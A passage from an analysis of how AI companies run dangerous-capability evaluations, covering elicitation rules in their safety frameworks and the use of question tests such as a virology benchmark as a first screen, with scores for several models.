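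Companies' frameworks are sometimes stricter on elicitation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, calls for tests at the highest capability settings, with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also aims to give models suitable scaffolding. But a framework can leave a lot of room. Meta says in its report that it prioritised elicitation but left out fine-tuning. A company can also revise its framework more easily than a government can change a law.

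### Question tests as a first screen

OpenAI and Anthropic both save their most expensive tests for the models that seem to need them. OpenAI's framework first uses automated tests to look for signs that a model has reached a threshold, then deeper studies such as expert red teaming. Anthropic says it may skip trials with people for models that aren't more capable than its best existing ones, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

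This is a sensible use of question tests as long as the pass mark is strict, since a model that passes the screen may get no further study. Anthropic's mark on the Virology Capabilities Test is a reasonable choice. By that standard, Code World Model's 23.8% would just have counted as notable. (Its score comes from the questions without images and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the comparison is rough.)

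This screen no longer separates the leading models. Mythos 5.1 and the two earlier Claude models that Anthropic compared it with all scored more than twice the mark, so all three need deeper study. Small differences above the mark mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

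The screen is more useful for smaller and older models, including many open ones, whose developers may not be able to afford anything else. Even for these models, it detects only abilities that show up in answers. For a model built to write code or design proteins, a short automated coding or design task would cost little more than another question-answering test, and Meta already had the software to run one.
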